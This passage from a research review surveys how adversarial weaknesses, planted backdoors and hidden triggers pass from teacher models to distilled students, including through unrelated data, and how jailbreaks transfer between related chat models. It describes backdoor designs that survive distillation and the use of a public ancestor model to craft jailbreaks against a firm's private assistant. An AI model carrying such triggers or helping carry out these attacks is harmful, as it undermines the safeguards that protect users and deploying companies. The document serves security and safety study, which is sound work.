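Pradhan and colleagues also plotted the decision boundaries around one picture of a cat. Within a few pixel steps of the picture, the surrogate's boundary nearly coincided with that of the two teachers combined. Further away, the teachers still classified the image as a cat over large regions where the surrogate no longer did. If this is typical, a small perturbation should affect a distilled student much as it affects the teacher, but a larger one may move the picture into a region where the student no longer matches the teacher.

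Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 also reduced the success rate of the best surrogate's PGD attack from 95% to 85%. Mason-Williams and colleagues likewise found that higher temperatures weakened the transfer of a teacher's behaviour, including its errors. Higher temperatures flatten the teacher's probabilities, which may obscure exactly where its decision boundaries lie.

### Weaknesses planted in the teacher

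Someone who controls a teacher before its release can plant a weakness in it, as well as exploit the unintended ones that an outsider uses. Mason-Williams and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model that predicts text one character at a time. They replaced every "the" in the teacher's training text with "tha", then distilled students from that teacher. On test prompts, independent models wrote "tha" an average of 106 times and "the" 665 times. When the teacher's outputs had 90% of the weight in the loss, the students wrote "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times, close to the teacher's 454 and 285. At 10% weight, the students wrote "tha" no more often than the independent models.

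The student learns this error easily because words that begin with "th" are common in English text, so the teacher's wrong prediction appears throughout the student's training. A backdoor is harder to pass on because the teacher behaves normally unless the input contains a chosen trigger, and the student's owner has no reason to include that trigger in the distillation data.

Backdoors designed to survive distillation can still reach the student. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) first distilled language models from six teachers with backdoors of earlier designs. When the trigger was present, the students gave harmful answers less than 6% of the time, about as often as without it. Backdoors that the researchers designed to survive distillation succeeded up to about 60% of the time. These often worked even when the student was trained on a dataset the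 attacker hadn't anticipated, but the trigger still had to overlap somewhat with the text in that dataset.

*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) found the same for image classifiers when the attacker and the student's owner each had a different half of a dataset. On CIFAR-10, the triggers worked on distilled students between 61% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the student and the distillation method. The attacker had not seen the owner's images, but they came from the same distribution as the attacker's own, which is the mildest of the four degrees of ignorance.

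An experimenter can tell a planted weakness from a natural one by trying the trigger on a model that nobody has tampered with. Wang and Zhao tried the trigger from an earlier backdoor method on untouched CIFAR-10 models, and it fooled them 85% to 97% of the time. That trigger was mostly a universal adversarial perturbation, so its success on students was poor evidence that a backdoor had survived distillation. Wang and Zhao's own trigger fooled untouched models less than 5% of the time, so its effect on students must have come from the altered teacher.

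## Students trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated inputs

The students in the backdoor experiments trained on the kind of picture or text that they would meet later. A contractor might instead train the firm's small network on the teacher's answers to landscapes or random noise. Experiments since 2025 have shown that a student can learn a surprising amount from such unrelated inputs, so it might still share the teacher's weaknesses.

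### A network that learned digits from noise

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that broke a strict format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy's preference for owls rose substantially. Numbers from a model without the instruction served as the control. The same method passed on a tendency to give harmful answers. The researchers checked many of the number lists by hand and found no sign of the trait, and language models asked to detect it could not do so reliably. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

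Transfer depended on which models were paired. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in the small digit classifier described earlier, whose student is trained to match three meaningless outputs on noise images. In the version that Kitkana and Arora tested, the network has two hidden layers of 256 units, and all 13 outputs are computed from the second. Training the teacher on digits changes its hidden layers, which changes the three meaningless outputs even though they aren't trained directly. Training the student to match those outputs adjusts its own hidden layers. The student's ten digit outputs are computed from the same units, so they begin to classify digits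 too.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, confirmed that the student learns mainly through changes to its hidden layers. Their student, a network with one hidden layer, reached 75.16% accuracy on digits, and 73.11% when they trained only the hidden layer. When they trained only the connections to the meaningless outputs, accuracy stayed at 8.37%, no better than guessing. A student with different starting weights reached 9.52%. Noise also worked better than real digits as the student's input. They argue that this is because noise activates a wider range of the hidden units.

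### Why any input moves the student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that a student with the teacher's starting weights moves towards the teacher whatever inputs it trains on. For squared error, the argument takes a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ_T the change that training made to the teacher's. For an input x, let h_T(x) and h_S(x) be the outputs of the teacher and the student that the student has to match. The Jacobian J contains the derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀, with one row for each output and one column for each weight. If Δ_T is small, then before the student starts training,

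h_T(x) − h_S(x) ≈ JΔ_T

The loss is ½‖h_S(x) − h_T(x)‖², and its gradient with respect to the student's weights is about −JᵀJΔ_T. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by

Δ_S ≈ η · JᵀJΔ_T

The inner product of the student's change with the teacher's is

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η · Δ_TᵀJᵀJΔ_T = η · ‖JΔ_T‖²

The product is a squared length, so it can't be negative. This holds whether x is a digit, a landscape or noise, because the input affects the product only through J. The product is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on x unchanged to first order, in which case the student learns nothing from x.

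Suppose a network has three weights, and training changed the teacher's by Δ_T = (3, −2, 1). On one noise image, the output the student must match depends equally on the first two weights and not on the third, so J = (1, 1, 0). Training raised the teacher's output by JΔ_T = 3 − 2 = 1. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.1, 0.1, 0), and the inner product of this change with Δ_T is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, as the formula predicts. The student is now slightly closer to the teacher, although its second weight moved away from the teacher's.

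If the score for the digit 7 on some picture depended only on that second weight, the teacher's training would have lowered the score by 2, while the student's step raised it by 0.1. Being closer to the teacher's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a student answers more like the teacher, as Li and colleagues also point out. They looked for a case in which it does. Suppose the teacher took a single training step on one digit image. Let J_z be the Jacobian of the ten digit scores on that image, and c the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to those scores. Then Δ_T = −η_T · J_zᵀc, where η_T is the teacher's learning rate, and the student's step changes its own digit scores by

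J_zΔ_S ≈ −η · η_T · MMᵀc, with M = J_zJᵀ

The student's loss on the image changes by −η · η_T · ‖Mᵀc‖², which is never positive, so to first order the student can't get worse at an image it has never seen. A real teacher trains on thousands of images, and each of the other images adds a term that may raise or lower this loss. Li and colleagues argue that these terms mostly average out over many steps.

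At each step of a full training run, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's actual loss with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. This slight alignment still caused all of the learning. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell from 55% to 10%.

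The second student matched the teacher's three outputs on noise as closely as the first did. Two students can therefore match the teacher equally well on their training inputs even though only one has learned to read digits. Similarly, only one of them could have inherited the teacher's weaknesses.

### Whether the starting weights have to match

The theorem shows that shared starting weights are enough for the student to move somewhat towards the teacher, but not that they are necessary. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave parts of the student's network new random weights before training it on noise. They call the connections to the ten digit outputs the class head and those to the meaningless outputs the auxiliary head.

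The student still learned to read digits when both hidden layers had new weights, provided it had enough meaningless outputs to match. It also learned when it had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and when it was a convolutional network. The convolutional student needed smoothly varying noise, because independent random pixels don't reliably activate its features. A new auxiliary head severely disrupted learning, and a new class head prevented it.

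Each meaningless output is a fixed random mixture of the values in the last hidden layer. If the student uses the same mixtures, matching enough of them on enough images forces its hidden values to resemble the teacher's, whatever its starting weights. The noise doesn't train the student's class head, so the head can translate those values into digits only if it is nearly the same as the teacher's.

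Li and colleagues' student with different starting weights fits either explanation if its heads were new as well. Shared starting weights aren't always enough. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer much wider while keeping the starting weights identical, the student's accuracy first rose and then collapsed. In very wide networks, the heads drifted too far during training to remain compatible.

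The class head is less of an obstacle for the firm. Its contractor's student also learns from unrelated pictures, but the firm then trains a new last layer on staff photographs, and this layer can adapt to whatever values the student produces. The outcome depends on whether those values resemble the teacher's.

Results from language models complicate the dispute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with versions that differ in random starting weights and training data. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and measured how much more probability each student gave the animal than a control student did. The table shows the share of runs that beat every control, which would rarely happen by chance, and the median increase among only those runs.

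| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
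| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues found some transfer with every difference they tried, but it was far weaker than between copies of the same model. In this table, "starting weights" means the random weights the models had before their original training. The theorem's condition concerns the weights the student has when it begins learning from the teacher, and only the "same model" rows meet it. The transfer in the other rows doesn't contradict the theorem, but must have another explanation.

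Part of the signal may not depend on the model. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the lists from a teacher with a favourite animal. They then took lists from the original model, which had no favourite, and replaced every number with a random draw that followed those frequencies. These lists passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own lists did for Pythia, but only 5% to 36% as much for OLMo.

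Studies also disagree about whether plain gradient descent is enough to produce the effect. The theorem assumes it, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reported that it failed in language models and that the effect needed an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Tang and colleagues produced the effect with plain gradient descent by using a much higher learning rate.

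### From weights to adversarial examples

An adversarial example made on the teacher fools the student if the two models' loss gradients with respect to the pixels are sufficiently aligned. The theorem concerns gradients with respect to the weights, on the student's training inputs. To connect the two, let g₀ be the starting network's pixel gradient on a picture of a digit, and let H describe how that gradient changes with each weight. After small changes to the weights, the pixel gradients are about

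g_T ≈ g₀ + HΔ_T and g_S ≈ g₀ + HΔ_S

The theorem guarantees that Δ_T · Δ_S isn't negative. The changes in the pixel gradients have the inner product

(HΔ_T) · (HΔ_S) ≈ η · Δ_TᵀHᵀHJᵀJΔ_T

and this can be negative. In the network with three weights, suppose that the gradient for one pixel depends only on the second weight. The teacher's training changed that gradient by −2 and the student's step changes it by +0.1, so on this pixel the student becomes less like the teacher.

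The problem doesn't arise in a linear model with one output, because the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is the list of weights. This is why the distilled linear student discussed earlier could never have negative alignment with its teacher. The same guarantee would hold in a deep network if the training inputs determined all the weights. They don't in the digit experiment, because 60,000 noise images with three outputs each give at most 180,000 equations for about 270,000 weights.

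The shared term g₀ also matters, because two networks that start from the same random weights may keep some of the same sensitivity to pixels even if neither learns from the other. If a teacher's adversarial examples unusually often fooled a student that started from the teacher's initial weights, the cause could be those shared weights rather than the teacher's answers.

A literature search found no study that crafts adversarial examples on a teacher and tests them on a student trained only on unrelated inputs. The closest measurement is by Lukas and colleagues. Their students inherited the teacher's wrong labels through a second collection of pictures, but those pictures showed the same ten classes. *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs* (2019) describes training a copy on noise images and the target's class probabilities. This is nearly the contractor's method, but the aim was to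 steal the model.

*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) tested transfer from student to teacher. The attacker trains a copy of the target model on the target's answers, in one case its answers to pictures from a different distribution, then crafts adversarial examples on the copy and uses them on the target. Transfer was high at the larger perturbation budgets, but this is weak evidence that the copy inherited the target's vulnerabilities, because large perturbations also transfer between unrelated models.

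Training on numbers can change how a model represents pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a model that processes both text and images. They trained 56 students on number lists from teachers that loved an animal, a colour, a pattern, an art style or an everyday object. In 53 of the students, the internal values for unrelated pictures moved towards those for pictures of the teacher's favourite. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4% of the distance between the values for pictures of the favourite and those for pictures of other animals or colours. In a test with owls and crimson, the shift was about the same whether the teacher loved or hated them.

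Much of this shift came from a constant vector that the student adds to its internal values for every input. Amjith and colleagues added that vector to the original model, without any training, and produced about twice the student's shift. Adding the vector just before a linear output layer would change the scores but not their pixel gradients, so the student would be no more vulnerable to the teacher's adversarial examples. Adding it in earlier layers could change the gradients, because later layers aren't linear. The study didn't test adversarial examples.

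### Planted mistakes and hidden triggers

Several experiments have tested whether a specific fault can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a network to recognise digits and clothing, then made a faulty teacher by continuing the training with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the original network, and they trained it only to match the teacher's digit scores on pictures of digits. They then counted how often the student confused trousers and sandals.

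A student network with one narrow hidden layer made the swap 41% as often as its teacher. This relative rate was lower for wider networks and almost zero for convolutional networks. It was 95% for a quantum neural network, which computes with the states of quantum bits.

Zhang and Chen explain the differences by how much of the fault is visible in the outputs that the student matches. If Δ_T is now the weight change that introduced the fault, a student that trains until it matches the teacher recovers about

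Δ_visible = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹JΔ_T

where I is the identity matrix and λ a small number that keeps the inverse stable. This is almost the same projection as for the distilled linear student, applied to the change in the weights. The student inherits the fault to the extent that Δ_visible still points towards the swap. In the convolutional networks, recognising digits and recognising clothing apparently depend on such different directions in the weights that the digit scores reveal nothing about the swap.

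An adversarial example resembles a trigger because the model behaves normally until it receives a particular kind of input. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contains a woman's name and in English otherwise. They collected number lists from the teacher and kept the half most characteristic of it. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next number in these lists, which contained no names or French.

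The three teachers in the experiment responded in French to 95.5% of prompts with a woman's name. Their students did so for 23.5% of these prompts, and for none of the prompts with a man's name or no name. With women's names that the teachers hadn't trained on, the students' rate was 20.2%, so they had learned a rule rather than a list of names. Individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on only the numbers, without the teacher's probabilities, they needed 50 times as many lists, and the rate peaked at 17.0%.

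In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found much weaker transfer. Their teachers refused 99% to 100% of requests that contained a trigger made of common words such as "name" and "many". The table gives the average refusal rate of four students when the trigger was present.

| What the students trained on | Refusals with the trigger |
|---|---|
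| Nothing (before distillation) | 0.75% |
| The teacher's number lists | 1.12% |
| The teacher's probabilities on number prompts | 5.00% |
| The teacher's replies to ordinary instructions | 1.12% |
| The teacher's probabilities on ordinary instructions | 57.50% |

Science knowledge, a broader trait, passed through the same number lists more easily. The smallest student scored 50.0% on a set of science questions before distillation. It scored 56.3% after training on numbers from a teacher trained on similar questions, and 47.4% after training on numbers from a teacher that wasn't. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that such knowledge changes the teacher's probabilities in many places, while a trigger changes them only where it appears. In the theorem's terms, JΔ_T is close to zero on every input without the trigger. This may also explain why Dubiński and colleagues did better, since they kept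 the most characteristic lists, where the teacher's training had changed its answers most.

Both studies planted the behaviour deliberately, while ordinary adversarial examples exploit whatever the teacher happened to learn. Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples exploit features the model uses on ordinary pictures. If they are right, those features affect the teacher's outputs on many inputs and should pass to students more easily than a rare trigger. Blind spots like those Nakkiran exploited may have no effect on the teacher's answers to noise.

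### An experiment that would settle it

The digit classifier is small enough that an experimenter could test this directly. Teacher A would start from weights θ₀ and learn digits from half of the training images. The experimenter would then compare five other models.

| Model | Starting weights | Learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Student of A | θ₀ | A's meaningless outputs on noise |
| Student of A with new hidden layers | Heads from θ₀, the rest random | A's meaningless outputs on noise |
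| Control with A's start | θ₀ | The other half of the digits, with correct labels |
| Independent model | Random | The other half of the digits, with correct labels |
| Student of another teacher, B | B's starting weights | B's meaningless outputs on noise |

The first four models separate the two possible causes, A's starting weights and A's answers. The last follows Ojha and colleagues, who tested whether distilled students were more vulnerable to all adversarial examples or only to their own teacher's. The experimenter would craft examples on A and on B and try both sets on both students. If learning from noise simply produces fragile networks, the two sets will fool each student about equally often.

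The models need similar accuracy for their transfer rates to be comparable. Students trained on noise vary widely in accuracy from run to run, and one that misclassifies half of all digits will seem easy to fool. Using more meaningless outputs would raise the students' accuracy, and stopping the labelled models' training early would lower theirs to match. The transfer rate should include only pictures that every model classifies correctly before the attack and that A misclassifies afterwards. Early stopping can also change the size of a model's gradients, so the experimenter should report each model's white-box error rate and gradient alignment with A.

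The perturbation budget has to be small. At the usual L∞ limit of 0.3 for digits, adversarial examples often transfer even between unrelated networks, so extra transfer to the student would be hard to detect. Testing several smaller budgets, with random noise of the same size as a baseline, would show where inheritance begins to matter. It would also help to count how often a model gives the same wrong digit as A, since two models that share a weakness should make the same mistake. The results vary so much that the experiment would need many repetitions, but each would be quick because the networks train in five passes through the data.

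If A's examples fool both of its students more often than the independent model, A's answers pass on the weakness, even when the training inputs are private and unrelated. If they fool only the models that start from θ₀, the weakness comes from the starting weights, and the contractor could avoid most of it by starting from random weights. If all the models do about equally badly, the examples exploit features that any network learns from digits, and the teacher gives the attacker no special advantage.

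A second round could replace the noise with landscapes and the meaningless outputs with the public model's 2,622 scores, which is closer to what the contractor would do. Those scores contain far more information about the teacher than three random mixtures do, so even if the digit experiment showed no inheritance, the second round still might.

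## Language models that share an ancestor

Companies adapt public language models much as the firm adapted its face recogniser. Suppose the firm downloads a public chat model, fine-tunes it on its own support emails and puts the result on its website as an assistant. The firm keeps the emails and the new weights private, but the outsider can also download the original chat model. He wants a prompt that gets the assistant to answer a request it should refuse.

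### From pixels to prompts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A pixel value can rise by 1%, but a token can only be kept or replaced with another token, which may mean something different. The perturbation budget ε therefore has no direct counterpart in text. The attacker has to keep the meaning of the request but can change or add any amount of text around it. A prompt that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse is called a jailbreak.

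*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that text jailbreaks transfer between models because every model receives text through a shared, discrete tokeniser, which splits it into tokens. But different model families often split text differently, though a fine-tuned student normally keeps its teacher's tokeniser. This may be why the soft prompts Gupta and colleagues tested, which bypass the tokens, mostly failed on separately developed models.

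An attack's success is also harder to measure on language models than on image classifiers. Researchers can check a classifier's label against the correct one, but a written answer has to be judged harmful or not, usually by another model. A language model's output is also partly random, so the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

### Students of eight public chat models

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who knows which teacher the student comes from but never sees the student's training data. They fine-tuned eight public chat models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics, training each student for one pass through its dataset. The teachers had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning largely preserved this behavior. Without a jailbreak, both teachers and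 students gave almost no harmful answers.

The study's transfer rate counts prompts that succeed on both models:

(1/N) · Σᵢ J_T(xᵢ) · J_S(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of prompts. J_T is 1 if the judge finds the teacher's answer harmful and 0 otherwise, and J_S is the same for the student's answer. The rate is the share of all N prompts that work on both models, not just of those that work on the teacher. If 40 of 100 prompts work on the teacher and 24 of those also work on the student, the rate is 24%, although 60% of the prompts that worked on the teacher transferred.

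Tan and colleagues report that prompts made on a student's own teacher transferred to the student much better than prompts made on unrelated models. The table shows results for one standard automated attack, averaged over each teacher's five students. The last column shows results for a version of the attack that used two models at once, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B.

| Teacher | Attack on the student itself | Attack on its teacher | Attack on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B |
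|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

In the first row, the last column includes the students' own teacher. In the other seven rows, prompts made on the teacher worked on the students 21.5% of the time on average, compared with 9.2% for prompts made on the two other models. The prompts made on the teacher did worse only for DeepSeek's students, by less than two percentage points. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, because one used a single model and the other used two. Still, it's striking that prompts made partly on Llama 2 7B almost never worked on students of Llama 2 13B, a larger model from the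 same company and release.

As with images, attacking the student's own teacher gives less of an advantage when the attack is stronger. Tan and colleagues also devised a stronger attack, which succeeded 62% to 83% of the time on students of the attacked teacher that had been tuned on general instructions. It often succeeded more than 60% of the time on students of other teachers too. The choice of teacher still mattered for some models. Prompts made on Llama 2 13B worked 62% of the time on its own student but only about 37% of the time on average on the others. But prompts made on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's student than on Qwen's.

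How the owner fine-tuned the student made only a modest difference. The stronger attack succeeded an average of 75% of the time against the eight general-instruction students, 77% when the owner trained only small added modules (LoRA), and 67% when the owner trained the student further on human preferences. On two 70-billion-parameter models, which the researchers tuned only with LoRA, it still succeeded 52% to 64% of the time. Results were also fairly stable across learning rates and numbers of passes through the data.

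### Signs of transfer inside the teacher

An attacker who can't test a prompt on the student may want to predict whether it will work there. Tan and colleagues found that the teacher's hidden states, the values it computes internally while reading a prompt, contain some information about this. They trained a linear classifier on those values to predict which prompts would succeed on both the teacher and its students. They used the results for four students to train it and tested it on the fifth.

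With Llama 2 7B as the teacher, accuracy in predicting whether a prompt would transfer rose through the early layers and levelled off at about 75% or higher from roughly the fifteenth layer. Guessing would give 50% if half the test prompts transferred. Accuracy stayed at that level even when the fifth student was the only one trained on mathematics. Other teachers showed a similar pattern.

Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from recognising which prompts worked on the teacher. Under the study's formula, a prompt that fails on the teacher counts as one that doesn't transfer, so if the test included such prompts, the classifier could have done fairly well this way alone. Testing only prompts that fooled the teacher would measure transfer more directly.

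Tan and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the parts of the representation that matter for refusals mostly unchanged. This fits the very high similarity that Gupta and colleagues measured between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. It also suggests that not having seen the firm's support emails would hinder the outsider only a little, as long as the emails don't teach the assistant anything new about refusing.

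### Same data, different run

Two models from one company, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B, can share training data, architecture and safety training without sharing an ancestor. Those two also differ in size, so comparing them doesn't reveal which of these factors matters. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separated the factors using 150 small models.

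Chang and colleagues started from a public collection of 1-billion-parameter models. It included three models pretrained on each of 25 data recipes, where a recipe is a particular choice and filtering of text. The three models for a recipe differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They then safety-trained two copies of each of these 75 models, changing only the order of the examples between copies.

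Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts twenty times, and an automatic judge recorded how often it didn't refuse. This rate is the model's vulnerability to that prompt. To compare two models, the researchers calculated the correlation r between their vulnerabilities over all the prompts. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, which lowers r even between identical models, so they corrected it:

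r_corrected = r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b)

Here ρ_a and ρ_b measure how consistent each model's rates are between the two halves of its answers, adjusted to the full set of twenty answers. For a typical pair of models from the same run, the correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Same, without template and request effects | Reliable prompts that carry over |
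|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation between two models' rates by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by another 0.032. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in one model's rates that a linear prediction from the other's would explain. That share is 97% for models from the same run, 66% for models from different runs on the same data, and 61% for models from different recipes. The order was the same for all 25 recipes.

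Much of the agreement between unrelated models comes from prompts that are strong or weak against almost every model. The third column shows agreement after removing this effect for 1,212 prompts, each of which combines one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, leaving only the effect of the particular combination. Models from the same run still agreed closely on what remained, much more than models from different runs did.

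The last column is the most relevant to an attacker. Among prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, it shows the share that the other model also failed to refuse that often. An average model failed to refuse about 22% of all prompts that often, so even the 58.7% for unrelated models is far above chance. When a prompt didn't transfer between models from the same run, it usually fell just short of 90% on the second model. Out of 240,825 comparisons, only one had a prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other.

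Which jailbreak template worked best also depended on the run. The best template for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. The recipe mattered more for how often a model failed overall. It explained about half of the variation in average vulnerability, although this share was much smaller with a different judge.

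Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The starting weights and data order were identical, but tiny differences in graphics processor calculations made the runs diverge. Models from these repeats correlated at 0.844, close to the 0.814 for ordinary runs on the same data. In another test, pairs that shared only their random starting weights correlated at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither those weights nor the data order correlated at 0.823. Shared random weights matter a great deal in the short subliminal-learning experiments with digits, but they had no detectable effect after pretraining on 100 billion tokens, so a shared ancestor here means a shared trained model.

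Runs differ partly in how strongly each prompt activates a model's internal signal for refusal. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues replaced this value in one model with the value from a model of another run. This closed 49% of the gap between the two models' correlation and the correlation within a run. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the models agreed less than before.

These models are small, and the judge often missed refusals. It put average vulnerability at 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after a check against human labels. Sharing a training run still mattered when the researchers labelled answers from four of the models by hand, and it also mattered in models with 150 and 300 million parameters.

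### When the safety data change

The figure of 0.984 is weak evidence about attackers who don't know how the target was tuned. The models in each of the closest pairs were trained on exactly the same safety data and other examples, only in a different order. Both were also tuned from the same base model, which hadn't yet had safety training, so the study compares sibling models rather than a teacher and its student.

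Chang and colleagues tested the harder case on one training recipe. They replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of safety training with the same number from other public collections. They left the other 755,338 examples and the later training stage unchanged.

| Safety data of the two models | Same pretraining run | Different runs, same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Original for both | 0.985 | 0.814 |
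| Replacement for both | 0.966 | 0.788 |
| One of each | 0.558 | 0.470 |

Sharing a pretraining run still helped when the safety data differed, but by 0.088 instead of about 0.17. Two models from the same run with different safety data were less alike than two from different runs with the same safety data. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they limit their claim about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training.

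The correlation between models from one run fell to 0.390 on prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. On human-written jailbreaks from the HarmBench benchmark, it was 0.821, higher than for different runs with the same safety data. The original safety examples included WildJailbreak's training prompts, so removing them probably changed how the models handled that kind of prompt in particular. Average vulnerability also fell, from 49% to 25% by the judge's count.

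Whether unseen data protect a language model therefore depends on what the model learns from them. The students in Tan and colleagues' tests inherited a chat model's refusals and were then trained on coding, mathematics or general instructions. If a company instead starts from a base model and does its own safety training, knowing the base model helps an attacker much less. A company that only fine-tunes a public chat model on support emails is much closer to the case Tan and colleagues tested.

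The pattern of a model's weaknesses can also reveal its ancestor. Chang and colleagues compared vulnerabilities across models and, when safety training was unchanged, matched all 75 to their sibling from the same run. Fifty randomly chosen prompts were enough 98% of the time. When the safety data differed, all twelve models tested still matched the right run by thin margins, but this took 3,211 prompts, and 50 prompts gave the right answer only 14% of the time. At twenty answers per prompt, the full comparison takes 64,220 queries, far more than the fingerprinting tests for image classifiers.

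### Models that resemble each other

An attacker may have a model that resembles the target without sharing its weights. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues found that jailbreaks they had made on Vicuna, an open model, worked better on OpenAI's GPT models than on some competitors' models. They suggested that this might be because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs, but they didn't test that guess by training another surrogate without those outputs.

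In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the idea more directly on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

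To measure similarity, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, and then compared the resulting sets of links for two models:

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

G₁ and G₂ are the sets of links between neighbouring prompts in the two models. The measure is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no links. Like CKA, it doesn't change when the models' internal values are rotated.

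Transfer was never weak between highly similar models. In these pairs, the average harmfulness of one model's answers to a prompt predicted well whether that prompt could draw a harmful answer from the other. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so low similarity doesn't guarantee safety. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

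Transfer also depended on the type of jailbreak. The version of the study published in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that prompts asking a model to play a character transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. It attributes the difference to natural language exploiting representations that many models share, while ciphers rely on the quirks of a single model.

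Similar models might share weaknesses for some other reason, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar on purpose. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse. They never used the teacher's responses to such requests.

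Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, came when a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters learned from the largest Gemma 2 model. The two models shared about 44 of every 100 neighbours before training and 59 afterwards. After training, jailbreaks that worked well on the student succeeded more often on the teacher in all three pairs, as did new jailbreaks developed on the student.

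This supports Zou and colleagues' suggestion, since learning only from harmless answers was enough to make a better surrogate. Comparing it with students of another teacher, as Ojha and colleagues did for images, would show how much of the gain was specific to the teacher. The attacker also has to collect tens of thousands of answers from the target, which the outsider can't do by default. The outsider's jailbreaks go in the opposite direction, from a public teacher to a model that someone distilled from it. Jailbreaks may transfer better in one direction than the other, even though the similarity measure is the same in both.

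### Many products, few ancestors

When many companies build on the same model, an attacker can reuse an attack across their products. Tan and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which companies have adapted for customer service, document processing and writing code. A jailbreak developed on such a model may work on products the attacker has never heard of, including some that don't exist yet. None of these studies counts the products that share an ancestor, and companies don't always disclose which model they built on.

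Language models can also be related through distillation, so a list of fine-tuned models would miss some relatives. Angell and colleagues note that small models in a family are often distilled from a larger one or trained on the same data. When they distilled one Llama model into another, similarity hardly changed, they suspect because there was little left to gain.

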